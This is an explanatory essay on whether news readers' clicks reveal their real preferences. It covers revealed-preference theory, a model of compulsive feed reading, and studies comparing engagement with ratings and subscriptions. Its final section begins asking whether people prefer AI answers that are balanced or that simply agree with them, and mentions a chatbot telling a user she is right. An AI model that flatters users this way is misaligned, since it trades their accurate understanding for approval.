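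The two experiments also measured different kinds of balance. The popularity of Facts Only is evidence that people want less opinion, whether or not they also want to hear both sides. The Facebook users, by contrast, built a more mixed set of partisan sources.

The app gave 747 people an easy way to compare a liberal and a conservative account of the same event, and almost none of them used it. That counts against a strong desire to hear both sides, though comparing the accounts meant switching the whole app back and forth and reading each story twice. Neither experiment offered one article with the best arguments for and against, which is what Ana told the pollster she wanted.

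## When is a choice evidence of what a person wants?

Economists have traditionally worked out what people want by watching what they choose. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand on choices alone, without guessing what shoppers think or feel. In his approach, revealed preference theory, economists test whether a person's choices are consistent. If Ana takes a tabloid when she could have had a broadsheet, she should never take the broadsheet when the tabloid is also on offer. Her choices also mustn't form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If they pass these tests, an economist can describe her as ranking newspapers from best to worst and always taking the best one available.

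Consistent choices don't have to reflect a person's tastes. Suppose Ana always taps the story at the top of her screen, and the app always puts the angriest story there. She consistently chooses the angriest story, but only because of where the app puts it.

An economist who infers a preference from a choice also has to assume that the person knew the options and paid attention to them. That assumption is often wrong for news readers. Many of the Facebook users in Braghieri and colleagues' experiment badly overestimated how reliable their pages were, and D'Ignazi and colleagues found that moving an article up the list increased its clicks.

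For a choice to be evidence of what a person wants, the person must also be able to act on their own judgement. Capozza and colleagues cite an estimate by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use, or about 48 minutes a day.

Finally, nobody else should have set a default, because people can keep a default for several reasons. *Nudging to donate organs* discusses the possibility that people treat a default as expert advice, either because they have no settled preference or because they prefer whatever the experts recommend. A reader who left the news app's slider on Regular may have liked that version, never thought about the setting, or assumed the designers knew best.

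### Manifest and true preferences

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist Harsanyi wanted to judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's preferences, so he had to decide which preferences count. He used the term manifest preferences for those shown in people's behaviour, which can rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or a passing emotion. A person's true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a suitable state of mind. A considered want is less demanding than a true preference, since it requires someone to be informed but not to know every relevant fact.

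Harsanyi also separated personal preferences, which guide everyday behaviour, from moral preferences, which people form in the rare moments when they give everyone's interests equal weight. When Ana says she wants "both sides", she may be expressing a moral preference. If she means that a city's residents vote more wisely when its newspapers are fair, she can sincerely want balanced news to exist without wanting to read it tonight.

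In *How are preferences revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) also distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They identify five factors that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits arrive at different times. All five are common in news. People follow pages because a friend shared a post, face more articles than they can compare, and reject outlets they have never read. Publishers write headlines to attract readers. An angry story is enjoyable now, while the benefit of understanding a ballot measure comes later, if it comes at all.

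Beshears and colleagues also name six kinds of evidence about normative preferences. The table matches them with the nearest examples from research on news.

| Evidence | What researchers do | Nearest example in news |
|---|---|---|
| Active decisions | Get people to choose instead of leaving things as they are | Follow and unfollow buttons on Facebook |
| Asymptotic choice | Look at choices people make after long experience | Students in Beijing renewing their access |
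| Informed preferences | Explain the options before people choose | Reliability scores next to the buttons |
| Reported preferences | Ask people | The Reuters Institute's survey |
| Aggregated revealed preferences | Combine many people's choices so that errors cancel out | Total reading time for each version in the news app |
| Structural estimation | Fit a model that separates the causes of a choice | The weights on accuracy and agreement in the newsletter study |

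None of these is sufficient alone. Combining choices removes only random errors. If an alarming headline biases everyone's choices in the same direction, a billion clicks will contain the same bias as a thousand. As for surveys, a passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Revealed preferences* (2008) recommends giving people's reports about themselves only "some standing".

### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

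Kleinberg and colleagues turned their potato chip story into a mathematical model. It shows how a company that wants to please its users, and has no interest in advertising money, could still make them worse off.

Suppose Ana reads a feed one story at a time. Four numbers describe her visit:

- v̄ is the average value of a story to her deliberate self, as long as that self still wants to read.
- W is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere.
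- q, the "span", is the probability after each story that her deliberate self wants another.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that a story hooks her impulsive self, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to.

Her visit has two phases. In the first, she reads because she wants to. This lasts 1/(1 − q) stories on average, and each one leaves her better off by v̄ − W. Then her deliberate self has had enough, but she can't leave until a story fails to hook her. She reads another p/(1 − p) stories on average, gains nothing from them and loses W each time. Adding the phases together gives

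Stories read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Her deliberate self can foresee all this, and stays away from the feed if the expected welfare is negative.

Let W = 1, v̄ = 2 and q = 0.8. Ana then wants to read five stories per visit on average, and each story gives her a net benefit of 1. The table shows what happens as the company makes the stories more moreish and changes nothing else.

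| Moreishness (p) | Average stories per visit | Average welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The company sees only the middle column, so each change looks like an improvement until p passes 5/6 and Ana abruptly quits. Her reading peaks at p = 5/6, where she reads ten stories per visit and gets no benefit from them.

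Longer visits can also reflect higher welfare. If the company had kept p at 0 and raised q to 0.9 by finding stories that held Ana's interest, she would also read ten stories, but her welfare would be 10. A more detailed log of visit lengths may not distinguish such cases, because swapping p and q in this model leaves the probability of every visit length unchanged. With v̄ = 4, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 and a feed with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 both produce visits of six stories on average, but Ana's welfare is 14 on the first and 2 on the second.

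Making stories harder to put down can also help her, if her deliberate self enjoys them more as a result. If v̄ = 2 + 0.8p and the other numbers are as in the table, her welfare rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero when p reaches about 0.9. Good writing might work like this. A well-told story about rent control is harder to put down than a dull one, and she may be glad of that.

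Engagement can rise while the reader's welfare falls, even when the content isn't moreish. If an outlet spreads one explanation over many thin articles, q might rise to 0.9 while v̄ falls to 1.4. With p = 0, Ana reads ten stories instead of five, but her welfare drops from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content, or longer-lasting but less valuable per item. Maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising welfare if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value.

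According to the model, a company could also look for longer visits by fewer people, which would be a warning sign. Another would be users leaving as soon as the feed suggests a break, because a break gives the deliberate self a chance to take over.

All of this shows what could happen, but the size of p in a real news feed is an open question. The assumption that users foresee their own behaviour is also doubtful, since Capozza and colleagues report that people underpredict how much they will use social media. Suppose p is 0.9 but Ana thinks it is 0.8. She keeps visiting because she expects a welfare of 1, but she gets −4. Her continued visits then don't even show that the feed is better for her than nothing.

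The model also concerns how much people read, whereas the dispute over balance is about what they read. It would apply to slant if people found like-minded stories harder to stop reading than two-sided stories they valued equally on reflection. That is plausible, but Kleinberg and colleagues don't test it.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that designers who learn from behaviour want to know about a mental state, such as a preference, but observe only the behaviour it helped to cause. The inversion problem is working backwards from the behaviour to the mental state, much as a submarine's crew uses the timing of an echo and the physics of sound in water to work out how far away the seabed is. The problem is easy to overlook with clicks because they seem to need no interpretation.

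More data about a person's choices doesn't settle whether they want what they choose. With enough clicks, an algorithm can predict almost perfectly that Ana will open the story about lying landlords. But it can predict this equally well whether she values the story or can't resist it, so its accuracy isn't evidence of either. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Human bias in algorithm design* that sophisticated, accurate algorithms fail to reflect users' preferences because of psychological biases in users' behaviour.

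The same problem arises when the people in the data are experts. Software that reads X-rays usually learns from radiologists' diagnoses, and radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift, when they are tired. The software learns from those errors too. Paid raters who compare chatbot answers could similarly pass on their lapses.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing behaviours that involve more and less thought. They describe an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues (2022), which found that the feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race, although users said they valued those posts just as much. The algorithm that suggests new friends showed no such pattern. People seem to choose friends more deliberately than they react to posts, and in a laboratory version of the task, time pressure increased the bias. These results suggest that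 quick, automatic reactions contribute to the bias.

Suppose angry stories receive 40 percent of an app's clicks but only 30 percent of its comments, which take more thought. The designer could give comments more weight, but even comments aren't fully deliberate. One more step towards deliberation would reduce the angry stories' share to 20 percent if it had the same effect as the first, or to 25 percent if it had half the effect. The designer can't tell from the data which is right, because none of the recorded behaviour is fully deliberate. That would take a psychological theory precise enough to predict amounts, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan concede that such theories are rare in psychology.

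Correcting for a known bias can make choices better evidence of what people want, even without a full understanding of how they choose. Search engines once treated a click as a sign that a result was good. Eye-tracking studies then showed how much people favour results near the top, and engineers corrected for it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. They add in a footnote that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean", and their critics doubt that the idea of true preferences has much meaning.

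### Is there a true preference to find?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the practice of removing mistakes from people's choices to recover what they really want. They argue that it assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person's faulty psychology, and that nothing in psychology supports the existence of this agent.

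People's choices sometimes change for no good reason. In a 1990 experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and then asked to sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but it isn't obvious which figure is the mistake.

Their main argument uses Joe, an ordinary man who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. They imagine a SuperReasoner who has Joe's feelings but unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not settle how much health matters compared with enjoyment. If they don't, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does. Correcting all of Joe's mistakes would then not give him a stable preference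 between cake and fruit.

The same argument applies to news. Suppose Ana has every fact about rent control, a quiet evening, and a choice between a lively column and a careful explainer. She might still choose whichever is at the top, even though she knows what each offers. There may be no further fact about which one she really wants.

We also can't assume that slow thinking supplies the missing preference. Infante and colleagues point out that the conscious, reflective part of the mind evolved later than the automatic part and may mainly assist it. It might help a person check a sum or resist a biscuit without having its own complete ranking of options. They accept that a two-self model may be reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try to quit, but are more sceptical of using it for everyday inconsistencies. Compulsive scrolling is closer to the drug users' case than preferring one headline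 to another is.

The same objection applies to survey answers, because they also depend on context. When people judge their lives as a whole, they give too much weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about. Similarly, a pollster who asks Ana about impartial news draws her attention to impartiality, and she may then give it more importance than she usually does. She may also admire impartiality as an ideal without intending to read impartial news.

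A company that overrules her clicks in favour of that ideal risks paternalism. Infante and colleagues compare this to a parent limiting a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right to limit it, but the child isn't mistaken in wanting chocolate, because it really is pleasant. Calling an adult's choice a mistake makes overruling it look like help. Similarly, a designer who thinks people ought to read balanced news can describe that opinion as the users' own deeper wish, and users can't easily prove otherwise.

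### Replies to the critics

Some defenders answer that correcting preferences doesn't require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality (how people reason) from structural rationality (whether their attitudes fit together), and bases the correction of preferences on the second. Ana's tap on the landlord story, her regret the next day and her aim of voting wisely don't fit together well. Anyone, including Ana, can see this without supposing that a wiser Ana lives inside her. But she could restore the fit by giving up any of the three, and consistency alone doesn't determine which one she should give up.

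The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, but doesn't think that satisfying them is itself what makes a life go well. He considers them good evidence when people are well informed, undistorted by flaws in their thinking and concerned with their own interests. On this view, one can discount a rushed click as weak evidence without believing that a complete set of true preferences exists. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise Hausman, but in their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

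People also side with their slower judgements on their own initiative. According to Capozza and colleagues, some social media users set binding limits on their screen time and are willing to pay to keep them. The Facebook users who got buttons also moved slightly towards their stated ideals, so those ideals were at least partly sincere.

Sugden's side could answer that paying for a limit on Monday and scrolling on Tuesday are simply two choices in two contexts. This is hard to refute in general. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* explains that some theories in this field infer welfare from behaviour by assuming that what is good for a person doesn't vary with context, while others assume that the consumer is sovereign. If Ana's choices vary with context, we have to either accept that what is good for her varies too or overrule some of her choices.

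Choices are harder to interpret when people's tastes change over time. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* points out that people sometimes choose for a future self with different tastes, such as a keen meat-eater who comes to love salad. The students in Beijing who paid to renew their access made a better-informed choice than they could have made before the experiment, but the experiment had also changed them. Giving the later choice more weight is reasonable if they had learned what the newspapers were like, but less so if they had only formed a habit.

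A method by Bernheim and Rangel, which Infante and colleagues describe, offers a compromise. Researchers first set aside choices that people made when they couldn't attend to or understand the options, then rank two options only if the remaining choices agree. If Ana picks the two-sided article whenever she is informed and unhurried, whatever its position or label, we can say that she has a considered want for it. If her pick still changes with the label, the two articles stay unranked, and the researchers have tested for a considered want without finding one.

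### Which claims about news survive

If Sugden is right that no settled preferences underlie our choices, many findings about news would still hold, because they describe behaviour. People would still click more on articles near the top, follow different pages when given buttons, and pick Facts Only more often than any other version when they have a slider. A model trained on rushed clicks still might not predict unhurried choices.

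Claims about factual mistakes would also hold. Infante and colleagues accept that people err when they choose a more expensive energy tariff for the same electricity, because price ranks the options objectively. Someone who wants reliable news but follows a page that regularly publishes false stories makes a similar mistake, as does a voter who avoids a speech because they wrongly expect to feel terrible while watching it. In each case, the facts show that the choice doesn't serve the person's goal.

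Claims about what people want deep down are the ones in doubt. Chopra and colleagues could still say that Facts Only was popular under the conditions of their experiment, but not that this revealed readers' "true preferences". Kleinberg and colleagues could still say that a feed frustrates the deliberate self, but they would need a further reason to treat that self's welfare as the user's welfare. The opposite claim, that clicks prove people really want outrage whatever they tell pollsters, would fail too, because it also treats what people want in one context as what they truly want.

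A company still has to put something at the top of Ana's feed. Infante and colleagues allow economists to make inconsistent preferences consistent for use in a model, as long as they don't claim the result is what the person truly wants. They also mention Sugden's alternative of judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people. By that standard, a designer would worry less about whether Ana's taps or her survey answers show what she really wants, and would give her an easy way to switch between a feed based on her taps and one based on her stated interests.

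## Do clicks, ratings and payments favour the same content?

Articles often rank differently by clicks, reader ratings and subscriptions sold, so a company's choice of measure can affect which articles it favours. Most of the known differences concern negativity, topic and hostility rather than balance.

### Negative headlines

The headline experiments mentioned earlier come from Upworthy, a website that tested different versions of its stories on visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these randomized trials, which covered about 105,000 versions and 5.7 million clicks, and found that each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent. If 200 out of 10,000 visitors would have clicked on a headline, one more negative word would attract about five more clicks. Few people would notice the difference,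 but a website that keeps the winner of every test will drift towards more negative headlines.

Rewarding clicks also changes what people write. Capozza and colleagues describe an experiment by Berger (2026) in which German journalists wrote more negative and more emotional headlines when they were paid for attracting attention. In a matching experiment, attention-grabbing headlines drew more readers, but those readers learned less. In Serra-Garcia (2026), American freelancers who were rewarded for attracting attention wrote less informative summaries of scientific studies, and those summaries got more clicks. When a Kenyan news outlet paid its journalists per click, they wrote less local news and more attention-grabbing political stories.

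### Visits and subscriptions

A newspaper with a paywall can compare what people click on with what they pay for. In *What do news readers want?*, Martin, Pfiffer and Vasserman (2026) used four years of records from a daily newspaper in a large American city, covering 605 million article visits and more than 55 million paywall encounters. Non-subscribers could read two to four articles in a 30- or 60-day period before the newspaper blocked the next one and offered them a subscription.

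The newspaper never showed readers how many free articles they had left, and it changed the limit several times. Two people with similar habits could therefore hit the paywall on different articles more or less by chance. One might be trying to open a story about the school board, and the other a celebrity interview. If such readers subscribe more often when the paywall blocks the school board story, they probably value that kind of story more than celebrity interviews.

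Syndicated advice columns drew the most visits of any category. But readers were more likely to subscribe when the paywall blocked a story on public health, the economy or local politics than when it blocked one on local sports. The researchers estimate that readers would pay roughly twice as much for the average article by a local news reporter as for the average one by an entertainment writer.

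An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose the paywall stops 10,000 people at an advice column, of whom 5 subscribe, and 1,000 people at a story about the city's housing budget, of whom 3 subscribe. The column leads by ten to one on visits and only five to three on subscriptions, while the housing story brings in six times as many subscriptions per blocked reader.

That last comparison could be misleading, because a popular column attracts casual readers who would never subscribe to anything. Martin and colleagues found that the most engaged group of readers was more than 100 times as likely to subscribe at the paywall as the least engaged, so they compared readers with similar recent histories. The results were similar when they also accounted for the topics each person had read before.

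After subscribing, people read about twice as many articles, but a smaller share of them were hard news and a larger share were advice and entertainment. Apparently, people prioritised hard news when reading more meant risking the paywall. They may also have run out of hard news they wanted to read. Either way, an editor who looked only at subscribers' clicks would underestimate how much hard news had helped persuade them to subscribe.

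According to the researchers' model, a newspaper maximizing traffic would cut local news reporters and hire many more entertainment writers, while one maximizing subscription revenue would do the reverse. Both would employ more health reporters and fewer crime reporters.

Capozza and colleagues conclude that engagement data severely underestimate demand for investigative journalism. Their evidence is more direct for health and local politics than for investigative journalism, because only 1.3 percent of the newspaper's articles counted as investigative. The local news and health teams produced more investigative articles per additional reporter than other teams, but extra digital subscriptions would not have covered an additional reporter's salary on any team. The newspaper would need a subsidy of about $11,000 for each extra investigative article.

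The study covers 2020 to 2023, so the pandemic probably inflated the value of health news. A subscription is also an imprecise measure of what one article is worth, because access to the rest of the newspaper accounted for roughly 95 percent of a subscription's value for the more engaged readers. The study also measured topics rather than slant, so someone who subscribed to read a story about rent control might have chosen one that gave only the tenants' side.

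### Divisive articles

Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, come closer to addressing slant. They followed every registered user of a major European newspaper's website for 40 weeks in the late 2010s. They used language models to score articles, counting an article as polarizing if it took one political side or used emotional us-versus-them language.

The researchers used weekly changes in what the newspaper published to separate the effect of polarizing articles from differences between people who read many of them and people who read few. Suppose Ana mostly reads about housing and Ben mostly reads about sport. If the housing coverage becomes more divisive one week, Ana's exposure rises more than Ben's, even though their tastes haven't changed. This method, called a Bartik instrument, works only if editors aren't responding to what readers like Ana already want. That is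 plausible here, since this newspaper's editors planned topics in weekly conferences without using page-view counts.

When the newspaper supplied more polarizing content, people spent more time on the site but were no more likely to subscribe. Us-versus-them language had the strongest effect on time spent.

The researchers also compared readers in the newspaper's home country, which held a federal election during the study, with readers in a neighbouring country with the same language but no election. During the election, polarizing articles made people less likely to subscribe and more likely to cancel. The researchers estimate that one extra click on an article with us-versus-them language lowered the weekly chance of subscribing by about 1.6 percentage points.

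That estimate is hard to take literally. The average weekly chance of subscribing was 0.63 percent, so a drop of 1.6 percentage points is possible only for people who were much more likely than average to subscribe. An election might also affect subscriptions in other ways, for example by giving people more free political coverage elsewhere. The finding that polarizing articles hold attention without increasing subscriptions is therefore better supported than the estimated size of the loss during the election.

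Yan and Miller also tested whether readers wanted articles they agreed with. They estimated each reader's politics from local election results and from what the reader had read earlier. These estimates didn't predict how polarizing content affected the reader's time on the site or decision to subscribe. The newspaper published articles from both sides on economics, globalization and the environment. When it published more articles opposing a reader's earlier leaning, the reader read more of them, at least in proportion to the increase.

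The researchers interpret this as a taste for balance. But nearly everyone saw the same homepage, and people who read whatever was on it would behave the same way. The result is better evidence that readers don't avoid opposing articles than that they seek them out. It fits Levy's finding that Facebook users clicked on posts from opposing outlets when those posts appeared in their feeds.

These readers had also chosen a newspaper known for covering positions across the political spectrum. Someone who pays for a partisan magazine may be paying for the us-versus-them language. The Reuters Institute found that people who prefer like-minded sources are more likely to pay for online news, so payment doesn't always favour balance. Divisive articles may put off subscribers mainly when such articles conflict with what the newspaper promises.

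### Twitter's ranking and users' ratings

On social media, researchers can compare engagement with ratings of the same posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. At the same time, they collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

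Each participant then judged all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each one came from. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also rated its slant, its hostility and how it made them feel about each side.

The table shows how the tweets in the engagement-based feed differed from those in the newest-first feed.

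| Measure | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
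| Wanting to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows show that engagement and ratings don't always conflict. Twitter's own experiments had shown that its algorithm kept people on the site longer than a newest-first feed did. Overall, people also slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm picked. They disliked its choices only for political tweets, where it favoured anger most strongly.

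The researchers then built an imaginary feed from the ratings. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets as 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

But the improvement came almost entirely from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents and less hostility towards their own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. If Ana rated tweets this way, her feed would lose landlords' insults to tenants but keep tenants' insults to landlords.

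This differs from Agan and colleagues' audit of Facebook, in which ranking by what people said they valued reduced favouritism towards friends of their own race. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, whereas the racial bias is more automatic. If so, giving people time to think would reduce the racial bias but might not reduce the political one.

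The pool of available tweets also limited the result. Half of it came from the engagement-based ranking, so it may have contained few polite tweets from the other side. Ana might reject every landlord's tweet in her pool because they are all insulting, but she might welcome a thoughtful one.

With only three possible scores, many tweets tie. Suppose Ana wants more of seven tweets, is indifferent to eight and rejects five. The seven go into her feed, and three of the eight fill the remaining places. The researchers originally picked among tied tweets at random. When they instead chose the least hostile of the tied tweets, the feed contained much less hostile content, without the increase in like-minded content. Breaking ties this way can often make a feed calmer without overruling people's ratings.

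### Replies on X

Engagement can mean agreement or anger, and a ranking that counts both as interest will show angry users more of what angers them. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) traced this problem to one kind of engagement. In September and October 2024, they collected posts from the feeds of 715 American X users. They asked these users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and scored the values that each post expressed.

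People tended to follow accounts whose posts reflected their values, but the posts that X's algorithm was more likely to promote tended to express values they cared about less. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that this mismatch arose mainly in replies. People often replied to posts that conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of their interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on the feed.

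X's 2023 weights, 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, show how this could happen. If 6.8 percent of interactions were replies and the rest were likes, every 100 interactions would produce 91.8 points from replies (6.8 × 13.5) and 46.6 from likes (93.2 × 0.5), so about two-thirds of the total would come from replies. With the newer reply weight of 5.0, their share would be about 42 percent.

X has changed its ranking since the study. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a post on X quoted by 404 Media that the ranking's prediction of replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, because angry replies led people to see more of it. He said X then increased the weight on predicted replies to friends' posts 15-fold, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The study was also observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch.

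The mismatch was larger for Democrats. Epstein suggested that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more inclined to argue with posts they dislike. If Democrats do argue with conservative posts and the algorithm then shows them more, their feeds become more mixed, but through hostile arguments. A feed based on their stated values would probably contain fewer conservative posts.

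The researchers recognise this risk. Epstein called the prospect of "value echo chambers" scary, and in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the senior author Michael Bernstein says that feeds shouldn't show people only what they agree with. Epstein also speculated that many people want to see diverse content, but conceded that this wish may not be one of the 19 values. If it isn't, a ranking built on those values would give it no weight, however common it is.

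In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from the same group, let X users set the 19 values themselves with sliders and re-ranked their feeds accordingly. They compared the new order with X's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.06, which means the two rankings put about 53 of every 100 pairs of posts in the same order, compared with the 50 expected by chance.

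Following an account is a more deliberate signal than replying to a post, but the algorithm can also influence whom people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to Capozza and colleagues, the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after switching it off. A feed of followed accounts therefore doesn't purely reflect what people would have chosen on their own.

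### Rating posts and building a feed

When people build a whole feed, they may include posts they would reject individually. After measuring the gap between engagement and stated preferences, Kim and colleagues asked each of their 20 participants to pick one of three imaginary users (a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative) and design a feed for that person. Participants described the values that should guide the feed, then ranked or discarded 15 real Facebook posts. Finally, they compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by total engagement on Facebook.

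Participants found their own feeds more satisfying than the engagement-based feed, and the posts near the top came from more reliable sources. Their rankings resembled the engagement-based ranking less than random rankings did. Participants' feeds leaned left on average and the engagement-based feed leaned right, but both mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources to a similar degree. Unlike the ratings on Twitter, participants' choices didn't push out one political side.

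The difference may come from the task. Ana might answer "no" to each of five landlords' posts because each time she would rather read something else, but still want one or two of them in her feed. She can't express that wish by rating posts one at a time. Someone who builds a whole feed can see that it has become one-sided and correct it.

But there are other explanations. Participants were choosing for someone else, which makes it easier to be high-minded. The researchers used imaginary users partly to get opinions about what feeds ought to contain, so the results may reflect what Harsanyi called moral preferences more than personal ones. Six of the 20 participants were political independents, and the pool of posts was already mixed. Having the same people rate posts individually and then build a feed for themselves would show whether the type of task explains the result.

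### Changing real feeds for six months

People's judgements of a few posts may not predict how they would react to a different feed over several months. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied such reactions in 9,386 people during and after the 2024 American election. A browser extension changed the posts participants saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five new rankings or to a control group that kept the platforms' own. They chose three of the five new rankings through a competition.

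| Ranking | How it changed the feed | Effect on hostility between parties (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
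| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Taken together, the new rankings reduced the researchers' index of hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. On a thermometer scale like Levy's, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 points, because people felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. All five estimates were in the same direction, but the experiment was too small to show that any ranking worked better than another.

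The researchers planned to test ten main outcomes, and the effect on hostility was significant only at the 5 percent level. If none of the rankings had any effect and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be about 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10). Similar findings elsewhere make the effect more believable. For example, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points by moving polarizing posts down people's X feeds for ten days.

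The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports small effects on engagement in both directions. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The researchers say they don't know why. If X's own ranking had already maximised the time people spent there, changing it should not have increased that time.

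Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by an average of 0.038 standard deviations. So people on X spent more time with feeds they may have enjoyed less, although the survey results combined all three platforms.

The drop came mainly from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones had no significant effect on people's experiences. People may therefore mind losing hostile posts less than being shown news or posts that challenge their assumptions. But Add News and Challenging Stereotypes also inserted posts from accounts people didn't follow, which could annoy them regardless of what the posts said. The team also didn't refine its rankings through user testing, which a company would do.

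Add News didn't significantly improve people's scores on a test of news knowledge, although it was designed to. None of the rankings had a significant effect on empathy towards the other party or support for political violence. The extension worked only on computers, so participants' phones still showed them the usual feeds. The experiment also couldn't measure whether people would write different posts to suit a new ranking if a platform adopted it for everyone.

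### Which gaps are well established?

The strongest evidence is about what attracts clicks. Thousands of randomized tests show that negative words attract them, and smaller experiments show that writing for attention can make headlines and summaries less informative. There is also good evidence that ranking by engagement promotes hostile political posts that people say they don't want. Two studies using different methods found this kind of mismatch, but both studied Twitter (now X), which has since changed how it ranks posts.

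There is less evidence for the gap between clicks and payments. The findings on hard news come from one American newspaper, and those on divisive articles come from one European newspaper. None of these studies collected clicks, ratings and payments from the same people for the same articles, so it is also unclear how well ratings and payments would agree.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that people click on slanted content but would rate or pay for balanced content. Twitter users' ratings reduced hostility, but did so by favouring the users' own side. The European readers read opposing articles when their newspaper published more of them, but may not have sought them out.

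A feed can become less hostile without becoming more balanced. Suppose Ana sees ten posts about rent control, five from tenants and five from landlords. Two of the tenants' posts insult landlords, and three of the landlords' posts insult tenants. If the company replaces the landlords' three insulting posts with calm posts from tenants, the number of insulting posts falls from five to two, but Ana now sees eight posts from tenants and two from landlords. If it replaces them with calm posts from landlords, the number also falls to two, and she still sees five posts from each side. A company that measured only hostility would rate the two feeds equally.

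## Do people prefer AI answers that are balanced or that agree with them?

In seconds, a chatbot can write Ana the two-sided article on rent control that she told the pollster she wanted, or tell her that she is right and the landlords are wrong.

In an international survey by Coelho and Hale, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI (cited in Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 2026). People's ratings of actual answers are harder to interpret, because how strongly people seem to favour agreement depends on the alternative researchers offer.

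### Balanced answers to political questions

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected Americans' ratings of AI answers on 20 disputed issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They picked disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly for or against a policy.

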